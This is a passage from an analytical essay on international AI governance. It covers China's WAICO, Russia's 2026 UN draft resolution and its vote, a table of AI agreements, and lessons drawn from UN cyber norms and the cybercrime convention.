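The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in the mid-2010s, had 57 founding members, almost twice as many as WAICO. Britain, France, Germany and Australia joined even though the United States discouraged its allies from doing so. The bank had money to lend, and Western companies hoped to win contracts from it. WAICO has yet to offer anything so concrete, and European governments have become more suspicious of China since the bank was founded.

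### A public good or Chinese influence

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to help poorer countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping describes it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and the agency says WAICO will help make AI an "international public good". Guterres, who attended the signing, called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

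The less friendly reading is that China wants an organisation that it can lead, that is based in a city it controls, and whose members will buy Chinese chips and models and adopt Chinese standards. The Trump administration had called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies a year before WAICO existed, so it was unlikely to see WAICO as a public good.

Both descriptions could easily be accurate. A ministry in Laos might get both training it badly needs and a chatbot that won't discuss Tiananmen Square. American aid programmes have often promoted American products too, and recipients were still better off. But the Chinese product may come with political censorship built in.

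WAICO's internal rules will be better evidence of its purpose than speeches. The important ones will set China's share of the votes, its power over the budget and its say in choosing the director. China has about a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, enough to block the most important decisions, but the bank has also earned a reasonable reputation by lending to standards similar to the World Bank's. If WAICO helped its members run models from any country, the suspicion that it exists to sell Chinese AI would be harder to sustain.

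WAICO is also in some tension with China's usual position that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's report, which recommends a UN-centred system, describes AI governance as fragmented and presents WAICO as a Chinese contribution to fixing this. WAICO, with its 29 members, could add to the fragmentation. It could also be a sensible precaution for a government that expects the United States to obstruct the UN's work, as Washington tried to do in February.

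American policy may help WAICO grow. The new licence rules for chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members, give officials there more reason to value an organisation that might offer them access to technology.

### The Russian resolution of November 2026

In November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on the UN's AI scientific panel and Global Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. The Assembly had created both the panel and the Dialogue by consensus 15 months earlier.

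Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. Russian outlets give 42, but their figure seems to come from a single source, Russia's mission to the UN. The figure of 47 is probably correct because it fits the turnout in other votes. It means 183 states took part in the AI vote, the same number as voted on a text about sand and dust storms and one fewer than voted on trade at the same meeting. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for the trade vote, which could indicate a copying error, but the turnout suggests otherwise.

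The 13-point draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports the panel and the Dialogue. It also calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an account in the Russian legal press. Kommersant quotes the draft's demand that human rights "be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system.

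The draft's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. North Korea's sponsorship suggests that the sentence about human rights in AI commits governments to very little. That sentence closely resembles the language of the American resolution of 2024, which most of the draft's opponents had supported. "Digital sovereignty" is more ambiguous. It can mean that a country runs its own data centres, or that its government decides what people may read online.

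EconoTimes summarises what the governments said about their votes.

| Government | Vote | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process in advance |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedure |
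| Britain | Against | The text did not have consensus |
| Mexico | For | But states should respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue |

The separate process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact. If so, the EU's objection follows from the 2025 compromise, in which negotiators replaced a declaration with consultations. A resolution that set priorities before those consultations would bring back some of what the negotiators had removed.

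Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, gave a different explanation. He said some states had opposed giving priority to helping developing countries and did not want the text to express concern that a few companies and countries hold most of the technology. The objections EconoTimes reports are not about aid, though governments don't always give their real reasons. Chumakov also acknowledged complaints during the negotiations that Russia was creating parallel processes, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most disputed passages.

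### Content, sponsor or forum

The choice of forum explains little of the European opposition, because European governments are willing to vote for technology resolutions in the General Assembly. The EU had welcomed the scientific panel there that February. In November 2025, the Assembly's Second Committee had approved a text on digital technology by 174 votes to 2, according to United Nations voting records. Argentina and the United States voted against it, and only Israel abstained.

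The forum explains much more of the American vote. The United States had already opposed the panel, which no hostile government had sponsored. It also voted against several of the committee's other texts that month, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports. It rejected the one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. It would probably have voted against almost any UN resolution on governing AI, whoever wrote it. Its complaint about favouring particular technologies may have been sincere, but probably did not decide the vote.

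The effect of Russia's sponsorship is harder to assess. On the day the Assembly created the panel, it also adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries in which Russia is the dominant member. Only the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. European governments therefore don't automatically vote against every text connected to Russia, though some may have abstained on this one. A text about AI governance matters more to them, and they may not have wanted Russia to write the official assessment of the first Dialogue. Chumakov said Russia had not meant to split the consensus, but *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the vote as a challenge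 to the West, which would not have reassured European governments.

The EU and Canada probably objected mainly to content and procedure, with Russia's sponsorship making the dispute worse. A vote on the same text sponsored by Brazil or Costa Rica would test this better. Without one, nobody can say how many of the 57 votes were against the draft itself rather than against Russia.

Support for the draft extended beyond Russia's friends. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. Brazil and India are democracies that want more technology and a larger say in the rules, and the draft promised both. Still, 79 votes is a modest result for a text about helping developing countries, which make up about two-thirds of the UN's members. China's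 "peaceful uses" resolution received 105 votes in 2024.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Approval would give Russia a resolution to cite, but it would not give the panel more money or pay for a Zambian delegation. It could also make the 2027 Dialogue harder, because the co-chairs will have to find common understandings among governments that could not agree on how to describe the first Dialogue.

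## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Since 2021, governments have negotiated at least 22 texts and channels on AI or the technology trade behind it. In the table, "access" marks texts that are mainly about who gets the technology, which the control, competition and shared-risk framings don't capture well. The framing labels are judgements, and several texts mix two framings. "Statement" includes UN resolutions because they are not binding.

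| Text or channel | Date | Main framing | Subject | Joined | Refused or withheld support | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN "peaceful uses" resolutions | 2021–2026 | Competition | Limits on technology trade | 105 states in 2024, led by China | 53 against in 2024, mainly the US and allies | Statement |
| REAIM, The Hague | Feb 2023 | Shared risk | Military AI | More than 50, including the US and China | – | Statement |
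| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Shared risk | The most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | – | Statement |
| American UN resolution | Mar 2024 | Access | Safe civilian AI for development | All, without a vote | – | Statement |
| Seoul AI summit | May 2024 | Shared risk | Safety, innovation, inclusion | US, Britain and others | China | Statement |
| Chinese UN resolution | Jul 2024 | Access | Skills and equipment | All, without a vote | – | Statement |
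| Council of Europe convention | Sep 2024 | Control, as a danger | AI and human rights | 21 signatories by June 2026, including the US and EU | China took no part | Binding rule, with security exceptions |
| REAIM, Seoul | Sep 2024 | Shared risk | Military AI | More than 60, including the US | China | Statement |
| Lima statement | Nov 2024 | Shared risk | Decision to use nuclear weapons | US, China | – | Statement |
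| UN military AI resolution | Dec 2024 | Shared risk | Military AI | 165 in committee, including the US | Russia, North Korea | Statement |
| Paris summit | Feb 2025 | Access | Inclusive, sustainable AI | China and others | US, Britain | Statement |
| UN scientific panel and Dialogue | Aug 2025 | Access and shared risk | Civilian AI | All, by consensus | US and Paraguay opposed the panel's members in 2026 | Channel, loosely |
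| UN military AI resolution | Dec 2025 | Shared risk | Military AI | 167 | US, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi | Statement |
| UN nuclear command resolution | Dec 2025 | Shared risk | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | All nine nuclear-armed states, among others | Statement |
| UN autonomous weapons resolution | Dec 2025 | Shared risk | Weapons that select targets | 164 | US and Russia against, China abstained | Statement |
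| REAIM, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | Shared risk | Military AI | 45, including Britain and France | US, China | Statement |
| New Delhi summit | Feb 2026 | Access | Spreading AI's benefits | More than 80, including the US and China | – | Statement |
| WAICO | Jul 2026 | Access | Cooperation on AI | 29, including China, Russia and Brazil | US, Canada, Britain, EU members | Organisation with no known rules for AI |
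| US–China incident channel | Sep 2026 | Shared risk | AI incidents | US, China | – | Channel, not known to be working |
| Shenzhen understanding | Nov 2026 | Shared risk | Humans in military decisions | US and China, by the American account | – | Less than a statement |
| Autonomous weapons mandate | Nov 2026 | Shared risk | Weapons that select targets | Members of the weapons convention, by consensus | Russia and the US resisted stronger wording | Talks only |
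| Russian UN draft | Nov 2026 | Access | Civilian AI | 79 in committee, including China, India and Brazil | 57, including the US, Britain and EU members | Statement |

None of the 22 texts reaches the top rung. The Council of Europe's convention is the only one that sets binding rules on how governments use AI, and it has broad exceptions for security. The United States and China both accepted at least nine of the texts. None of these nine provides for inspectors or penalties. Only one of them, the American resolution of 2024, touches on what police may do, and its pledge is unenforceable.

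A text's framing does not predict its support very well, and who was asking and what they asked for seem to matter more. Two texts on military AI, two months apart, were both framed around shared risk, but one won 167 votes at the UN and the other 45 signatures at A Coruña. Support for texts framed around access ranges from full consensus to 29 founding members.

### Four explanations of who agrees

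Regime type explains membership in WAICO better than it explains the other cases. Brazil was the only "free" country among the founders named earlier, and the main Western democracies did not join, but neither did most authoritarian governments. Regime type fails badly as an explanation of the vote on the 2025 military AI resolution. The United States and Israel voted against it with Russia and North Korea, while most democracies and most autocracies supported it.

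The nuclear command resolution is the strongest evidence that a state's military stake in AI affects which limits it accepts, because Britain and France rejected it on the same day that they accepted a broader text on military AI. The signatures at A Coruña don't fit this pattern, since Britain, France and Pakistan signed, while Mexico and New Zealand, which would give up much less by limiting military AI, did not.

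China's record is the best evidence that a state's support for a text depends partly on who controls the forum. China apparently voted for the UN's military AI resolution in December 2025, but two months later it declined to sign a text on the same subject at a summit series that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. The two texts differed, so the comparison is imperfect. The Paris summit is the hardest case to explain this way, because China signed and the United States and Britain refused, even though the host, France, is their ally.

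The change of government almost fully explains the shift in American votes on military AI. The United States voted yes under Biden and no a year later under Trump. Klare connects the second vote with Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". But a country's position can also change under the same leader, as China's did when it endorsed the REAIM text in 2023 and refused the next one in 2024.

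Military stake and change of government are the better-supported explanations, because in each case one country's behaviour changed while most other things about it stayed the same. But neither is completely separate from framing. Trump took office with a stronger competition framing, new officials and a dislike of UN bodies, and we can't tell from the votes which of these mattered most. His administration signed the New Delhi declaration and set up a channel with China, so it did not reject every agreement on AI.

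The 22 texts are not independent tests, because the American positions come from two administrations and the Chinese ones from a single leader. In most of the votes, the voters also gave up very little. The table makes agreement look easier than it is, since it omits texts that nobody proposed because they had no chance, such as a treaty on police use of facial recognition.

Russia's 2026 draft contains a sentence on human rights that closely resembles one in the American resolution of 2024. The American resolution passed without a vote, while the Russian draft split the committee. This is the closest thing to a test of how framing affects a vote, but it cannot isolate that effect because the sponsor, the American president and much of the rest of the text had also changed.

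### Information security or cybersecurity

Governments had a similar dispute about an earlier technology, computer networks, which offers a partial check. Western officials spoke of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and data, while Russia and China spoke of "information security", which also includes content. Russian and Chinese national strategies refer to "information space" and rarely to "cyberspace", according to Circuit's *The trouble with translating cyber*.

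Suppose someone in Berlin publishes an article in Russian that accuses a minister in Moscow of theft. A German cybersecurity official has nothing to investigate because nobody has broken into a computer, but a Russian information security official may see a hostile act. Russia's first information security doctrine, from 2000, was partly about preventing illegal "psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society", according to Just Security.

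Russia, China and some of their Central Asian partners proposed a code of conduct based on this idea to the UN in 2011 and 2015. McKune (2015) compared the two versions in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. The 2011 version made rights online subject to national law. The 2015 version cited international human rights law instead, but quoted mainly the part that lets states restrict speech, and left out privacy. A later proposal, the Russian Federation's *Concept of UN Convention on International Information Security*, asserts each state's sovereign right to manage its "information and cultural space".

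During 2012, American and British officials showed more interest in talks with Russia and China. Giles and Hagestad warned in *Divided by a common language* that engagement would be extremely difficult without agreed definitions. Guo and Zhang now make a similar argument about AI.

### How the 2015 experts agreed anyway

The UN's first expert group on the subject could not agree on a report in 2004. According to *Existing and potential threats* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the group had discussed disruptive online content as well as the use of computers as weapons.

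A later group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Belarus, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful attacks.

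The wording helped the experts agree, because they wrote about "information and communications technologies", which was neither side's preferred term. Most of the norms concern what states do to each other's computers, and few concern what citizens may read. The experts "noted" the Russian and Chinese code of conduct without endorsing it. They did include a norm on respecting human rights online, including privacy, which Russia and China could accept partly because it was voluntary.

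McKune describes this as one half of a two-track policy. Russia, China and their partners used the expert group to deal with hostile acts between states, and the wider UN to seek approval for controlling content at home. The dispute over content therefore continued outside the expert group.

Some important wording also stayed vague. The experts qualified their mention of the principles of the laws of war with "where applicable", and Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, found it unclear whether they had agreed that those principles apply to cyber operations or had only noted that they exist. China had blocked any reference to the principles in the previous group because it thought that including one would legitimise war in cyberspace. Grigsby expected each side to claim victory.

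The agreement is still evidence that governments with different vocabularies can have something in common to regulate. Twenty states disagreed about "information security" but shared an understanding of physical infrastructure such as power stations.

### What happened to the norms

Compliance was poor. In December 2015, about six months after the experts finished, a cyberattack cut power in parts of Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Meyer (2026), a former Canadian ambassador, writes that states have often broken the norms they agreed to, and notes that they have apparently planted malware widely in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems.

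The norm's wording also leaves a gap for malware of this kind. It covers activity that breaks international law and "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its use. Code that sits unused in a power grid has arguably not damaged or impaired anything, although its only purpose may be to do so later.

ICT4Peace's *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour*, also by Meyer, suggests that foreign ministries may be endorsing the norms while military or intelligence units break them. If so, different vocabularies are not the main problem. The same could happen with AI, because the diplomats who sign a declaration on military AI do not choose what the army buys.

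Nobody knows how many attacks the norms prevented, so calling them useless would be too strong. In July 2025, after four years of talks, all UN members reaffirmed them by consensus and agreed to create a permanent UN forum on the subject. In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) give much of the credit to the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, who sent delegations questions before each session and settled issues one at a time. They say the result would have been more ambitious without wars, worries about sovereignty and a dispute over whether to write new norms or carry out the old ones.

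The talks also produced a directory of officials whom other governments can contact after a cyber incident. It has been in use since May 2024, and states have practised using it in simulations. Such exercises are worth copying for the US–China channel on AI. Grigsby noted that when the G8 countries set up an earlier 24-hour network for cybercrime, many of the national contacts didn't answer the phone.

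But consensus required compromises, which Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) found raised "serious concerns". One weakness is that a state can still object to a company or campaign group taking part without giving a reason, though Meyer thinks the new procedure is slightly more transparent. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the permanent forum's first session, Russia disputed the choice of chair and insisted that the process be completely intergovernmental. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia was still pressing for binding agreements on "international information security" in July 2026.

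### The cybercrime convention

Russia had more success starting a treaty than controlling its contents. Russia never signed the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, known as the Budapest Convention. In 2019 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to begin work on a global convention, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024.

Even the convention's title was a compromise. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* explains that Russia objected to the word "cybercrime", and that negotiators put it in the main title but added a long subtitle about crimes committed using information and communications technology.

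The treaty's contents were closer to what Western governments wanted. Alexander Seger, writing in Just Security, says negotiators copied the core of the treaty from the Budapest Convention and rejected most of Russia's other proposals. They also kept the human rights safeguards that Iran, with Russian support, tried to remove. Seger used to run the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, so he has reason to present this as a victory for the convention. But Russia's behaviour supports his account. Its delegation complained that the draft did not fulfil the mandate, and Russia plans to ratify the treaty only with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

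Critics think the treaty still gives too much to repressive governments. Parties must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time when another party makes a valid request, though Meduza stresses they need not store everyone's traffic. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, points out that the treaty's list of core rights omits privacy and non-discrimination. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, says Russia could use the treaty to press the United States into helping with repression. Governments may refuse requests that amount to political persecution, so this protection depends largely on which government receives the request.

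Democracies have split over whether these safeguards are enough. Seventy-one states and the EU signed the treaty at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the number had grown to 96 by December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not signed, and its State Department told The Record after the ceremony that it "continues to review the treaty". Only three states have ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

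To get the treaty adopted, negotiators had also promised further talks on a protocol with additional crimes. This has revived the dispute about content, which now includes AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalize intentionally using AI to spread false information. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and "historical content", along with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed online.

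Faked videos can do real damage, and democracies punish some uses of them, but the effect of the Chinese proposal would depend heavily on who decides what is false. A Uyghur exile who used a chatbot to translate testimony about the camps might be covered if a Chinese court declared the testimony untrue. Germany would probably refuse to help with such a case, but a government that depended on Chinese loans might agree.

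The EU and Norway want any new offences to be specific to computers, and Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor any other treaty already covers the conduct. According to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, the United States thinks the talks are premature because the convention is not yet in force. Governments will meet in January to consider whether to negotiate the protocol.

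### Narrowing the subject

Negotiators can narrow a subject until both sides mean the same thing by it, and narrow rules are also easier to verify. The 2015 experts concentrated on attacks on infrastructure, and Biden and Xi limited their Lima statement to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

But the easiest part to agree on is often the least important. Biden and Xi left out of their agreement the warning systems that could lead a president to a terrible decision. Provisions that negotiators remove can also return in another forum, as Russia's list of content crimes did.

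The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends dividing AI governance among several institutions with different subjects and members. This would let a few governments with the relevant technology act on one problem without waiting for a global treaty on everything. The think tank also warns of gaps, duplicated work and governments choosing forums that favor them, and it calls cyberspace a "cautionary tale". It proposes agreeing on some shared principles first and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit.

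### Leaving key words ambiguous

Vague terms help states reach agreement quickly, but they make it harder to decide whether a state has broken its promise. For example, Grigsby counted 16 critical infrastructure sectors on the American list and nine on Germany's. The American list includes film studios, so North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures was probably an attack on critical infrastructure by American standards. A government accused of breaking the norm can pick whichever definition clears it.

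The US–China incident channel could run into the same problem. Suppose an American model produces a fake video mocking Xi, and it spreads on Chinese social media. Chinese officials could reasonably call this an *anquan* incident, since the word covers political stability. The American who answered the call would have to help censor the video or explain that it wasn't an incident. After several such calls, American officials might respond more slowly to a real emergency.

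A short list would help, covering incidents such as a model launching a cyberattack that nobody ordered or a developer losing control of a system. Negotiating it would take time, and the two governments might fail to agree, but they could at least discover their disagreement before an emergency.

Ambiguity does the least harm in an assurance game. When enmity is high enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, a government that relies on a vague promise could end up worse off than if it had received none.

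### Leaving out domestic uses

Governments of all kinds like to exclude domestic security from AI agreements because the exclusion protects their own police and intelligence services as well as their rivals'. The EU and the Council of Europe exempted national security, and the published results of the US–China talks don't mention surveillance.

The main objection is that the people under surveillance bear the harms of an agreement they had no say in. An AI incident channel doesn't help a Uyghur family whom the police have flagged, and the agreement may make the government that flagged them look more respectable. That government won't speak for them, and campaign groups that might do so can be kept out of some UN talks.

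Supporters of a narrow deal can reply that such a deal still reduces a danger to everyone, including that family. An engineered disease or an AI outside human control would also endanger people in Xinjiang. Insisting on limits to surveillance would probably end the talks without freeing anyone.

I find this reply convincing for an agreement that reduces the danger, such as a verified limit on the most dangerous models. It is much weaker for a statement that restrains nobody, like most of those in the table, because keeping quiet about mass detention would be a large concession to make for another declaration.

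A government that leaves surveillance out of an agreement can still address it elsewhere. The United States can negotiate on AI accidents while keeping Chinese surveillance firms on the Entity List. Dropping sanctions to get a signature would be a much more serious concession. Washington made a similar trade when it took the police forensic institute off the list in return for help with fentanyl.

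Leaving surveillance alone is also different from assisting it. The cybercrime convention requires states to help each other's police, but an AI safety agreement doesn't need to. It could state that nobody has to hand over data about individuals or remove political content. China might reject that sentence, which would give other governments good reason to ask what China expected the agreement to do.

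Including human rights in a security deal can sometimes work. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights alongside recognition of Europe's post-war borders, which it badly wanted. It went on jailing dissidents, but they could now quote a document that their leaders had signed. For a similar deal with China, Western governments would need to offer something it wants as much, and advanced chips may no longer be enough.
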